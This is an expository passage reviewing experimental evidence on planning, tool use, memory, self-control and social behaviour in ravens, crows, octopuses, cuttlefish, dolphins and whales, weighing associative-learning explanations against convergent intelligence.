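In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath answered this objection in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* by testing five ravens on tasks unrelated to hiding food. Ravens rarely use tools in the wild, and nobody has seen them barter. The birds learned to release food from a box by dropping a stone into it, and to give a person a bottle cap in exchange for food. Then, with the box or the person out of sight, each raven chose from a tray holding the stone or cap and three useless objects. It had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours to use what it chose. In some trials the tray also held a small piece of food, which the raven had to pass up to get a better reward later.

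| Conditions | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 | 25% |
| 17-hour wait | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 | 25% |
| 15-minute wait, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 | 20% |
| Almost no wait, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 | 20% |

The ravens also chose correctly in all eight of their first trials. If they had chosen at random among four objects, the probability of this would have been 1 in 65,536. But they already knew from training that the stone and the cap led to food and the other objects didn't, so the result shows only that they weren't choosing at random.

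Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, wrote that the experiment "does not demonstrate planning in ravens" and called for experiments that test other explanations directly. The main alternative is associative learning, in which an animal links events that occur together, or an action to its result. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, built a computer model of this explanation.

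Lind's simulated animal has two kinds of memory. One stores *v*, the value of performing a certain action in a certain situation. The other stores *w*, the value of being in that situation at all. When an action leads from one situation to the next, both change:

Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the new situation (high for food, zero for a box), *w*′ is its learned value, and α sets the speed of learning. The second equation is the temporal difference rule that Byrnes describes, without the discount for later rewards.

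The box acquires a value because it leads to food, and the stone then acquires one because it is useful at the box. The animal chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*^*v*, where *v* is the option's value. In Lind's simulations, the good food is worth 6 and every action starts with a value of 1. Once taking the stone is worth about 6, an animal choosing between the stone and three objects still valued at 1 will take the stone about 98% of the time, or about 96% if the tray also holds a piece of food worth 2. The simulated animal never imagines a future event, but its choices look like foresight and self-control.

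Lind simulated 500 animals and reproduced the main results, including the drop in correct choices when food was on the tray and the nearly perfect scores when there was no wait. Kabadayi and Osvath had taken the difference between those two conditions as a sign that ravens consider how far away a reward is. In Lind's model, scores rise when there is no wait because every correct choice brings food at once. But the simulated birds chose the stone less often than the real ones did, and food on the tray tempted them away from the bottle cap less. Lind concludes only that we can't rule out associative learning.

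The same doubt applies to apes. Lind's model also reproduced much of an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos, and *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) concedes that apes may choose a token simply because it has often brought them food. If Lind's explanation is right, ravens and apes would still resemble each other, but the resemblance would be less impressive. Most vertebrates can learn by association, so ravens and apes probably inherited the ability from a common ancestor.

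### A harder test of planning

A better test would make the most rewarded object the wrong choice. Such a test can be hard even for humans. In one experiment, children under five chose at random between two objects that had both brought rewards, although they remembered which problem they had to solve.

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, gave crows a test of this kind. The team included believers in animal planning and sceptics, and registered its methods in advance. The crows learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to open a platform and a hook to work a dispenser. They then practised a fixed routine with the tube. They saw the tube with food inside, chose one of five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and returned to the tube after ten more minutes.

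In the test, the crows saw the platform or the dispenser instead of the tube. A crow relying on past rewards should have taken the stick, which had brought the most food during practice. Only four of the nine crows that began training reached the test. In ten trials each, they chose correctly nine, seven, seven and three times. Choosing at random would average two.

This is better evidence of planning than the raven study, but it comes from very few birds, and Boeckle and colleagues do not completely rule out association. Seeing the platform might have reminded a crow of the stone, which it might still have had in mind five minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the bird before it chooses. A crow that is planning should then take the piece of apple instead of the stone, while one that has merely linked the platform with the stone should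 still choose the stone.

Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, reports that fewer researchers now explain animal behaviour by association alone. One reason is that some abilities need no experience. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), chicks can get round a barrier without training, even though they must first move away from what they want. This shows that birds have inborn skills, but it doesn't show that they plan.

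Emery and Clayton describe experiments in which several corvids learned a general rule, such as repeating a choice that worked and changing one that failed, and applied it to new problems, while pigeons learned each problem afresh. Pigeons can also learn by association, so corvids must have some further advantage. Lind thinks such differences between species could come from curiosity, attention and the number of things an animal tries. If so, a drive to explore is part of what makes an animal clever, though this doesn't show that every clever mind must have one.

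### Tools and hidden causes

New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs and cut stepped probes from pandanus leaves. A captive crow called Betty bent a piece of wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Emery and Clayton took this as a sign that she had some grasp of mechanical cause and effect.

*Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews tests of how deep this understanding goes. In one task, a crow had to pull food along a horizontal tube without letting it fall into a hole. Three of six crows learned to do this. They also realised that the hole was harmless when the tube was upside down, and they avoided a similar hole in a table. But they failed when the tube had two holes and only one had a base that would trap the food. Taylor concludes that the crows understood what happens to food near a hole but did not think about gravity.

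Other crows learned to work a platform by pushing it with their beaks. When researchers moved it out of reach, the crows dropped objects onto it, but they chose heavy objects no more readily than ones too light to work it. They seem to have understood that something had to touch the platform, but not that it had to hit it hard enough. Daniel Povinelli had argued that chimpanzees also notice regularities without reasoning about unseen forces. The resemblance between crows and chimpanzees may therefore include this limitation, though Taylor warns against treating failed tests as proof that an ability is missing. In a different experiment, New Caledonian crows could judge how heavy objects were by watching them move in the wind.

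New Caledonian crows can solve problems that require them to keep several steps in mind. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows problems that required using one tool to get a second, and the second to get food. A screen hid each stage from the others. Eleven crows began with a version in which they had to use a stick to fetch a stone, and eight eventually mastered it. Only four of eight mastered a harder experiment in which some trials required them to ignore the extra tools and go straight for the food.

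The stages were hidden from one another, so the crows could not have solved these problems just by reacting to what was in front of them. But most needed many rewarded trials, so they had plenty of chances to learn from the results. The best evidence against gradual learning comes from a crow called Saturn, who solved the stick problem in all of his first 20 trials. Yet Saturn then failed the harder experiment, so even a bird that plans well in one task may not do so in a slightly different one.

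### Ravens on a test for apes

A single experiment may also make a species look more intelligent than it is by testing what it does best. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, therefore adapted a set of tests from ape research and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old. In one physical task, a person shook one of two cups and lifted the other without shaking it, and the raven had to infer which cup held food from whether it heard a rattle. In one social task, the raven had to follow a person's pointing finger.

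The ravens did about as well at four months as at sixteen. Pika and colleagues found them similar to chimpanzees and orangutans overall, slightly worse at tasks about causes and communication, and clearly worse at keeping track of where things had moved. The evidence that the gap depended on the kind of task just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059, when the threshold is 0.05). The study tested only eight ravens, so its failure to find a difference is only weak evidence that there is none.

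The names of the tests can make the results sound more impressive than they are. The battery classes gaze following as "theory of mind", the ability to understand what others think or intend, but a raven can follow a person's gaze without knowing anything about that person's thoughts. Pika and colleagues point this out. They also deny that similar scores prove similar mental processes, or that eight ravens can represent the species.

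Results from parrots show how much the method matters. Four parrot species took a version of the same tests and did no better than chance in any area. Yet *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (2019) cites other experiments which found that African grey parrots can form abstract concepts and that Goffin's cockatoos can make or use tools. The ravens worked with the two people who had raised them, while the parrots worked with people who had not raised them, so the tests may partly measure how comfortable a bird is with its tester.

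Simpler abilities are more widespread. In a standard invisible displacement test, an experimenter hides an object in a container, moves the container and secretly leaves the object somewhere else. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* (2024) adds hornbills to the animals known to succeed, which already included great apes, corvids and parrots. This supports the weak claim that abilities recur, at least for keeping track of hidden objects. The evidence is much less secure for planning and for understanding other minds.

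### Different brains, partly similar parts

Emery and Clayton described corvids and apes as a case of "divergent brain evolution with convergent mental evolution". In mammals, much perceiving, planning and reasoning takes place in the neocortex, a sheet of cells arranged in six layers. It is the largest part of the mammalian pallium, the upper region of the forebrain. Birds also have a pallium, but its cells are mostly in clusters. Two of these, the nidopallium and the mesopallium, are especially large in corvids and seem to function similarly to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the mammalian neocortex.

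Corvids make up for their small brains partly by packing neurons tightly. Pika and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, which found that songbirds (a group that includes corvids) and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. These birds also have a higher density of neurons in the pallium than primates do. An ape still has more neurons in total because its brain is much bigger. Large numbers of neurons in the pallium therefore look like a convergent feature of clever birds and primates, though counting neurons doesn't show what they do.

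The wiring of the bird pallium is more like that of the mammalian neocortex than its lack of layers suggests. In 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls. In the sensory regions of the pallium, the fibres ran in two directions at right angles, much as they run along and across the layers of the neocortex. Since both pigeons and owls have this arrangement, it is probably common among birds and can't by itself explain why crows are cleverer than pigeons.

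Three studies published in Science in 2025 compared cells of the pallium, mainly in chickens and mice, to find out which of these similarities birds and mammals inherited. Zaremba and colleagues and Hecker and colleagues each found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, are very similar in birds and mammals, whose common ancestor probably already had them. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, differ more. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that in comparable sensory circuits, these neurons form in different parts of the embryo's brain and at different times in birds than in mammals. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately in the two groups, although partly from inherited cell types.

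Excitatory neurons in the bird mesopallium resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex, but it is unclear whether this is due to inheritance or convergence. Chickens are not known for their intelligence, so any convergence between them and mice concerns the ordinary processing of sights and sounds, not the special abilities of crows and apes.

Recordings from crows bear more directly on those abilities. In 2015, Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder reported that some neurons in the crow nidopallium respond most strongly to a particular number of items. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys do the same. Crows and monkeys have therefore converged in how they represent number as well as in ability, which is good evidence for the middle claim that mechanisms recur. But Minsky expected different minds to agree on number more than on other subjects, so we can't assume that crows and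 monkeys would represent a plan or a companion in similar ways.

### What ravens want from one another

Ravens form long-lasting pairs, and their wider groups often split up and come together again. According to *What constitutes "social complexity" and "social intelligence" in birds?* (2019), ravens use their knowledge of these relationships in many of the same ways as primates. It compares them with chimpanzees, which choose good partners for joint tasks, comfort friends after a fight and interrupt others who may be forming an alliance.

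The best evidence of something like sympathy comes from Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar, who watched what captive ravens did after fights. In 2010 they reported that bystanders often approached the victim and made friendly contact, especially after intense fights and when the two birds had a close relationship. A raven might do this because it cares about its friends, but also because a distressed partner is less useful or because it dislikes the sight and sound of distress. Researchers could learn more by measuring whether the bystander becomes stressed, and whether it still comforts the victim when it could instead move out of sight and earshot.

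In 2015, Jorg Massen and colleagues studied cooperation by giving pairs of ravens a platform that they could move only by pulling both ends of a string at the same time. The birds did this without training, and pairs that tolerated each other well were more successful. Sometimes one bird took both rewards, and its partner then tended to stop cooperating. The partner could have resented being cheated, or it could have learned by association that pulling the string no longer brought it food. The ravens also seemed to pay little attention to what their partners were doing, which makes it doubtful that they thought of the task as a joint effort.

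Emery and Clayton list ways in which various corvids protect their food from thieves, such as leading a rival away from it or pretending to hide something. These tricks are useful to any animal that wants to keep its food, so they are evidence of a similar instrumental goal, not of a shared taste for deceiving others.

Social life is a plausible explanation for some of these similarities. Seed, Emery and Clayton, in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, found that many proposed explanations for the intelligence of great apes also apply to corvids. But the effects of social life are hard to isolate, even for abilities. Pinyon jays and Mexican jays, which live in groups, could remember where another bird had hidden food two days earlier. Clark's nutcrackers, which are territorial, did no better than chance after one day. Social life may not explain this difference, because western scrub jays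 are partly territorial and also remember other birds' hiding places very well.

Social living doesn't reliably produce helpfulness in parrots either. *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm* (2019) describes African greys as sharing food and forming flocks of up to 1,200 birds. In 2020, Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern reported that greys would pass tokens to a neighbour who could exchange them for food, even when the giver got nothing in return. Blue-headed macaws, which are also social, mostly kept their tokens.

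## The evidence from octopuses, cuttlefish, dolphins and whales

Crows and apes both have vertebrate brains and live among companions they know. Octopuses and cuttlefish don't have a vertebrate brain, and most of them live alone. Dolphins and whales are mammals, like apes, but they have rich social lives in water. Studying cephalopods can therefore show which abilities evolve without a vertebrate brain or a society, and studying cetaceans can show whether social life has similar effects in water and on land.

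### A nervous system mostly outside the brain

A common octopus has about 500 million neurons. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, most other molluscs have about one ten-thousandth as many, and a bee has about a million. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) report in *Grow Smart and Die Young* that up to 60% of the octopus's neurons are outside the head, mainly in the arms. Most of the rest are in the optic lobes, and a small share is in the central brain.

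An octopus's arms can do a lot without its brain. They hold the instructions for their own basic movements, and they taste what they touch. Barton and Barrett note that a severed arm goes on exploring in complex ways, and that the parts of the brain that control movement contain no map of the body like the one in a mammal's brain. But the brain can also direct an arm. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, describes an experiment in which octopuses had to reach food in a transparent maze by sending an arm out of the water, where its chemical sensors were useless. They had to guide the arm by sight, and most of them managed it.

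Learning and memory in octopuses depend mostly on the vertical lobe, a part of the central brain that researchers have compared with the mammalian cortex and the bird nidopallium. In 2003, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that connections in this lobe grow stronger after repeated use, much as they do in the hippocampus, which mammals need for memory. This is some evidence that similar mechanisms evolve independently. But neurons that adjust their connections are widespread among animals, so octopuses and mammals may have inherited the basic process and then evolved separate memory systems that use it.

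Barton and Barrett think the differences matter more. They answer "not much" when considering how far similar pressures have given cephalopods and vertebrates similar intelligence. They argue that the body affects performance even on tests that are supposed to measure pure thought. For example, babies of a certain age keep reaching for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Psychologists have taken this as a sign that the babies lack a stable idea of the object, but some babies pass the test if they are standing up or have weights on their arms. Since such physical changes can affect a baby's score, we should be careful about comparing an ape's score with that of an octopus, which has eight boneless arms.

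### Jars, coconuts and aquarium lights

Octopuses pull apart the shells of clams and other shellfish or drill through them and inject a toxin, depending on the prey's size and species. In the laboratory, they have taken lids off jars, opened opaque boxes, and pulled L-shaped food containers out through narrow openings.

Researchers disagree about how clever this is. Amodio and colleagues say the octopuses' performance with the jars and the L-shaped containers does not fit simple trial and error. Hoffmann says the best-known jar experiment worked only with octopuses that had experience opening containers, and that octopuses are generally rather slow learners. He suspects this is partly because the tests don't interest them. Outside formal tests, some captive octopuses have learned within minutes to put out bright aquarium lights by squirting water at them.

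The best candidate for planning comes from wild veined octopuses, which carry halves of coconut shells across the open seabed and later fit them together as a shelter. The shells give no protection on the way, and they force the octopus to walk awkwardly on stiffened arms. The octopus may foresee needing a shelter, but Amodio and colleagues point out that it may also carry shells because it once escaped a predator while it had one. Lind raised the same doubt about ravens. Nobody has yet run the controlled experiment that could decide between these explanations.

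### Waiting for a shrimp

In a controlled experiment reported in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell and colleagues (2021) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one marshmallow now or two later. They gave six common cuttlefish a choice between two transparent chambers, one containing a piece of king prawn and the other a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer. Each animal could eat the prawn immediately or wait for the shrimp, but could not have both.

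ScienceAlert's *Cephalopods passed a cognitive test designed for human children* explains that the cuttlefish had learned beforehand that a door with a circle opened immediately, one with a triangle opened after a delay, and one with a square stayed shut. The delay began at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10. All six waited for the shrimp, and the longest delays they tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. They didn't wait when the shrimp was behind a square. This control shows that they were not just staring at the better food and ignoring the prawn.

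According to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks*, the longest waits are comparable to those of chimpanzees, and the cuttlefish turned away from the prawn as if to distract themselves. The researchers suggest that this patience is a by-product of camouflage, because a cuttlefish spends long periods motionless on the seabed to avoid predators and comes out only briefly to feed. If the researchers are right, cuttlefish and chimpanzees can wait for similar lengths of time for very different reasons, and a cuttlefish may have self-control only in feeding.

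The team also trained the cuttlefish to associate either a dark or a light marker with food, and then switched the markers. The animals that learned both the association and the switch fastest also waited longest. Researchers had found this link between self-control and learning in humans and chimpanzees, but never outside the primates. With only six animals, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to reach the usual threshold for significance, and one unusual cuttlefish can create or remove it. Temperament could also explain the link, since a calm animal might do better at both tasks.

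### Remembering what, where and when

Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago. Cuttlefish don't hide food, so Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, tested the same kind of memory with two foods that came back after different delays. The cuttlefish first learned that after a meal, prawn would be available again in one hour but shrimp only in three. Then, each day, the researchers marked two new places in the tank, one for each food, and let the cuttlefish eat at one of them. They put the markers back either one or three hours later. The right choice was the prawn place after one hour and the shrimp place after three. The researchers added the food only after the cuttlefish had chosen, so it could not choose by sight or smell.

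To pass, a cuttlefish had to choose correctly in at least eight of ten consecutive trials. This standard is fairly loose, because an animal choosing at random between two places would meet it about 5.5% of the time in ten trials, and would have further chances if it kept going. But all six young adults and all six old animals passed, so luck is a poor explanation.

The old cuttlefish, which were 22 to 24 months old and died of old age an average of about 26 days after the tests, passed sooner than the young ones. In humans this kind of memory is among the first abilities to decline with age, and monkeys and rodents show similar losses, mainly because of changes in the hippocampus, which cuttlefish lack. Schnell and colleagues are cautious about whether this difference in anatomy explains the difference in ageing, but either way, two animals can pass the same test with systems that fail in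 different ways.

Researchers call the memory "episodic-like" because human episodic memory includes the feeling of reliving an event, and no test of behaviour can show whether a cuttlefish has that feeling. Other experiments suggest the memory is fairly detailed. In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, cuttlefish learned to choose one panel if they had seen an item and another if they had smelt it. All five that took the final test could do this three hours after seeing or smelling an item that was new to them.

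Cuttlefish also adjust their eating to future meals. *Cuttlefish show flexible and future-dependent foraging cognition* reports that they ate fewer crabs during the day when shrimp arrived every night than when shrimp arrived at random, and that they changed their habits when the researchers swapped the schedules. They may have been saving their appetite for the shrimp, or they may have been less hungry after a steady supply of it. Even if they weren't less hungry, they could have learned that shrimp come after dark without imagining the future.

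### Why a short-lived, solitary animal would be clever

Researchers developed most theories of intelligence to fit primates. According to one, intelligence evolved for getting food that is hard to find and process. According to another, it evolved for managing relationships. Supporters of both usually add that large brains go with long lives, since a large brain takes years to grow and to bring enough benefit to make up for the resources it uses. Amodio and colleagues compared the main groups of clever animals and found that cephalopods fit only part of this pattern.

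| | Cephalopods | Corvids | Cetaceans | Apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term bonds | None | With a mate | With several companions | With several companions |
| Care of offspring | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifespan | 0.5–2 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years | Over 40 years |
| Danger from predators | High | Limited | Limited | Limited |

One explanation is that cephalopods became intelligent because they lost their external shells. About 530 million years ago, the shell of a snail-like ancestor became a float, and the animal evolved arms and a more centralised brain. About 275 million years ago, the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid took the shell inside the body, while those of octopuses lost it. This opened up new habitats and new kinds of prey, which favoured flexible behaviour. It also left their soft bodies exposed to fish, seabirds and whales. Animals that are likely to be eaten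 soon do best to breed early, so selection favoured fast growth and short lives.

Some of the evidence for the second half of this story is good. The nautilus, which kept its shell, lives for up to 20 years. An octopus from the deep sea, where predators are scarce, holds the record for guarding eggs, at more than 50 months. Sea slugs and their relatives are harder to explain. Several groups of them also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they protected themselves with poisons and stings and never became clever. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods' brains had already begun to grow before they lost their shells, so cleverness was available as a defence. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on the order of events in a single lineage, and we have no second lineage in which to check it.

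The claim that ecology mattered more than social life is easier to test, because cephalopods vary in both. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions in advance and went through 3,933 papers to collect data on 79 species. They based the predictions on a mathematical model in which a larger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge. In the model, animals that learn from one another can evolve large brains, and so can animals that learn alone, provided their surroundings are rich enough for what they learn to make up for the energy a large brain uses. Among solitary learners, group size should make little difference to brain size, or larger groups should even go with smaller brains.

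Basava and colleagues found that, after allowing for body size and ancestry, species living on or near the seabed had larger brains than those living in open water. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). Group-living species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the true difference could be zero (−0.26, interval −0.60 to 0.17). Michael Muthukrishna, who led the project, concluded in LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026) that "there's more than one path to evolving intelligence".

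The study supports that conclusion, though it can't show that a rich habitat causes large brains. It also doesn't rule out that relationships would affect a cephalopod's brain, because it recorded only whether a species is solitary or gregarious, and a gregarious squid may spend its life in a shoal without forming any relationships. Eleven species that tolerate neighbours, some of which form pairs, had somewhat larger brains if anything, but the group is too small and mixed to settle whether relationships matter. Barton and Barrett would add that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence.

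### What cephalopods seem to want

A mother octopus guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch, so she never raises her young. The deep-sea octopus guarded her eggs for more than four years, but this involved no relationship with the offspring and ended at the point where a mammal or bird begins caring for its young. Selection can evidently produce great sacrifice for the next generation without producing an animal that knows or comforts its young.

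Cephalopods also eat one another. Basava and colleagues found at least occasional cannibalism in 21 of their 79 species, but had no data for most of the others. An earlier review of a wider range of species found it in 34. This makes mating dangerous. Male algae octopuses avoid guarding a female when larger rivals are nearby, which lowers their chances of being attacked and eaten.

Such rivals give cephalopods reason to become skilled at dealing with others without growing fond of them. A small male mourning cuttlefish can show courtship colours to a female on one side of his body while imitating a female on the side facing a rival male. Observers have seen males do this only with one female and one rival present, perhaps because a second rival would see through the disguise. The trick is flexible and deceptive, though it doesn't require the male to imagine what his rival believes. It also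 shows that deceit can evolve in animals that don't form lasting societies.

Most octopuses live alone, but some live in clusters of dens and meet often, and mated pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus have shared dens and food. On the Great Barrier Reef, groupers signal the position of hidden prey to octopuses, as they do to moray eels, their usual hunting partners. This looks like cooperation, but nobody has yet seen an octopus catch anything during these hunts.

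A taste for exploring doesn't seem to depend on social life. In 1999, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported that two of eight octopuses repeatedly squirted water at a floating bottle, sending it round the tank and back, which they classed as play. If they are right, curiosity or something like it has evolved in a lineage only distantly related to ours. But the behaviour of two octopuses can't establish that every intelligent mind needs such a drive, a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

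### The octopuses on MDMA

Some evidence about social motives in octopuses comes from research on MDMA, or ecstasy. The drug makes people feel close to others, partly by acting on serotonin, a chemical messenger that most animals have. Edsinger and Dölen (2018), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, found that the part of the serotonin system that MDMA attaches to is much the same in octopuses as in humans. They then gave the drug to four California two-spot octopuses. Each could move between three chambers. One held an object, and another held a male octopus in a plastic container with holes. After the drug, the octopuses spent more time near the male and touched his container with the undersides of their bodies.

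Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019), in a commentary under the same title, argued that the experiment does not show that the drug caused the change. No octopus received a placebo between the two trials. Three of the four had already been in an earlier experiment with the same male, so they might have approached him because they had learned that he was shut in and harmless. The published data also listed identical times for those three animals in what seemed to be two separate trials. Edsinger and Dölen confirmed to the critics that they had used one trial twice, as part of the first experiment and as the baseline for the second. Octopuses also press their undersides against objects when hunting or playing, so the touching was not necessarily friendly.

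These objections are serious. In Neuroscience News' *Octopuses Given Ecstasy Reveal Genetic Link to Evolution of Social Behaviors*, Dölen herself called the results preliminary and said they needed replication. She also pointed out that octopuses suspend their hostility in order to mate, so they may have some mechanism for tolerating others that is inactive when they aren't mating.

If a larger experiment with a placebo confirmed the result, it would be evidence of homology, because the shared chemistry would date from before the two lineages split. That would weaken the case for convergence in social motives. Even animals as distantly related as octopuses and humans would have started with some of the same chemistry for responding to their own kind, an advantage no artificial system has.

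### The case for dolphins

Cetaceans descend from hoofed land mammals and have lived in the sea for about 50 million years. Marino (2002) argued in *Convergence of complex cognitive abilities in cetaceans and primates* that some cetaceans have converged with primates in social behaviour, understanding of artificial languages, and self-recognition.

The language evidence comes mainly from Louis Herman's laboratory in Hawaii. In the 1980s, Herman and colleagues taught two bottlenose dolphins, Akeakamai and Phoenix, small vocabularies of gestures or sounds for objects and actions, with rules for combining them. The order of the signs mattered, so the same signs could mean "take the hoop to the ball" or "take the ball to the hoop". Both dolphins could carry out many instructions they had never been given. This is strong evidence that they could combine familiar signs by a rule, but it doesn't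 show that dolphins have a language of their own, since people designed this one and taught it with rewards.

Dolphins also have very large brains. Lori Marino told Emory Report that they are four to five times the size expected for an animal that big, compared with about seven times for humans. The cortex is arranged very differently from that of primates, which is why Marino (2011), in *Cetaceans and primates*, calls cetaceans an "alternative evolutionary pathway" to complex intelligence. But both paths started from a mammal's brain, so dolphins show how far such a brain can be rearranged and still support similar abilities, but not whether a mind needs anything like a mammal's brain.

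In 2006 the neuroscientist Paul Manger questioned whether the size of cetacean brains has anything to do with thinking. He proposed that they grew large because they contain so many glial cells, which surround and support neurons and produce heat that would keep the brain warm in cold water. Marino and colleagues (2008) called this controversial and defended the usual view that the brain grew along with complex abilities, perhaps because of social life or because toothed whales have to interpret echoes. Manger's hypothesis is a good reason not to infer intelligence from brain size alone, but it does much less to explain behaviour, because a warm brain alone would not enable the dolphin Akeakamai to understand a new instruction.

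### Dolphins in front of a mirror

Most of the evidence for self-recognition comes from two animals. In 2001, Diana Reiss and Lori Marino drew marks on two captive bottlenose dolphins in places they could see only in a mirror. On other occasions they touched the dolphins in the same way with a pen that left no mark, so that the dolphins would feel the same thing. The dolphins went to a mirror and turned or stretched to expose the part the researchers had touched. They began inspecting themselves sooner when there was a real mark. Reiss and Marino concluded that the dolphins recognised themselves, as great apes do.

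A chimpanzee that passes the mirror test touches the mark on its own face, which is hard to explain unless it connects the reflection with itself. A dolphin has no hands, so observers have to judge from its posture whether it is inspecting a mark. Unmarked dolphins also twist and circle in front of mirrors, either because they are testing how the reflection moves or because they take it for another dolphin. Gordon Gallup, who invented the test, and James Anderson have argued that the only convincing and repeatable successes come from humans and some great apes.

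It is also unclear what passing the mirror test shows. Barton and Barrett note that various species, including fish, can use their reflections to guide behaviour towards their own bodies. Either a fish has a concept of itself, or an animal can pass the test with something simpler, such as learning that movements in the mirror match its own. If the second explanation is right, passing the test may show only that dolphins and apes share a skill with mirrors.

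### Brain size and group size

Comparisons across many species rely less on individual animals. In 2017, Kieran Fox, Michael Muthukrishna and Susanne Shultz collected data on brain size, social structure and behaviour across the cetaceans. They found that species with larger brains relative to their body size ate more kinds of prey and had a wider range of social and cultural behaviours, such as hunting together and learning from one another.

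Brain size had a quadratic relationship with group size. As Basava and colleagues summarise it, the largest brains belonged to species in medium-sized groups, while species in small, loose groups or enormous pods had smaller ones. This may be because an animal in a medium-sized group has to keep track of particular companions, whereas in a pod of thousands it can treat most of the others as a crowd. A shoal of squid is also a crowd, which may be why living in shoals is not associated with larger brains.

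Muthukrishna worked on both the cetacean and the cephalopod studies, which used the same model. It predicts a link between brain size and social life in cetaceans but not in cephalopods. The cephalopod study registered its prediction beforehand, and the prediction could have failed, so it would be unfair to that study to say the theory can fit any result. But the cetacean evidence is a correlation too. Large brains may have allowed complex societies instead of evolving because of them, and a varied diet could have favoured both.

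### What the statistics of whale song show

In February 2025, two studies reported that whale sounds share statistical patterns with human language. In one, Inbal Arnon, Ellen Garland and colleagues analysed eight years of humpback song from New Caledonia. They had to decide where one unit of song ends and the next begins, and they borrowed a method from research on babies. A baby hears speech without clear gaps between the words, but some sounds predict the next one better than others. In "pretty baby", "pre" is often followed by "ty", while "ty" can be followed by almost anything. The method calculates the probability that sound *y* follows sound *x*,

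*P*(*y* | *x*) = (number of times *xy* occurs) / (number of times *x* occurs)

and marks a boundary where this probability drops.

The units they found in this way followed Zipf's law, which holds approximately for words in all known human languages. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common. Common units also tended to be shorter. In the other study, Mason Youngblood compared 16 species of cetacean with 51 human languages. In 11 of the species, longer sequences consisted of shorter elements, a pattern also found in speech. Researchers had sorted the sounds of only five species into types, and in two of those species the more common types were shorter.

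None of these patterns shows that the sounds mean anything. A monkey typing at random with 26 letters and a space bar could produce 26^*n* different "words" of *n* letters, and each particular word becomes 27 times rarer with every extra letter. The frequency of the *r*th most common word is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*r*^1.01, which is very close to Zipf's law. Short words are also the most common, even though the text is meaningless. Whale song is not random, and the boundaries that Arnon and colleagues found are real regularities, but music has regularities too. To show that a unit of song has a meaning, researchers would need to show that whales use it in particular circumstances, or that whales that hear it respond to it differently from other units.

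The more likely explanation is learning. Humpback males learn their songs from one another, and a whole population may change its song within a few years. A song or language that each individual has to learn from others tends to keep the parts that are easy to pick up and remember, which is how Arnon and colleagues explain the resemblance. This would be a real convergence, because the common ancestor of humans and whales had neither speech nor song, but it would result from passing on sequences of sounds, whatever the sounds are for.

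### Helping and harming

Cetaceans help one another in ways that nobody has seen in an octopus. Adults often push injured companions or weak newborns to the surface to breathe, and whales coordinate to protect calves from predators. In 2018 a killer whale known as Tahlequah carried her dead calf for 17 days. This looks like grief, but a mother that keeps lifting a calf that isn't breathing might also be following an impulse that usually saves the calf's life. The two explanations are compatible, since human grief may itself be a painful consequence of an attachment that is usually useful.

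Humpbacks even protect other species. In 2017, Robert Pitman and colleagues reviewed accounts of 115 encounters between humpbacks and killer whales. When humpbacks interfered with an attack, the prey was another humpback only 11% of the time. Otherwise it was a seal, a sea lion, another kind of whale or, in one case, a fish. The helpers gained nothing obvious. Pitman and colleagues suggest that humpbacks respond to the calls of attacking killer whales before they know what the victim is. A rule such as "go and disrupt the attack" would have saved enough humpback calves to spread, and would protect seals by accident. This explanation resembles Yudkowsky's account of how sympathy spread beyond relatives, but the humpbacks may not need to feel anything for the seal.

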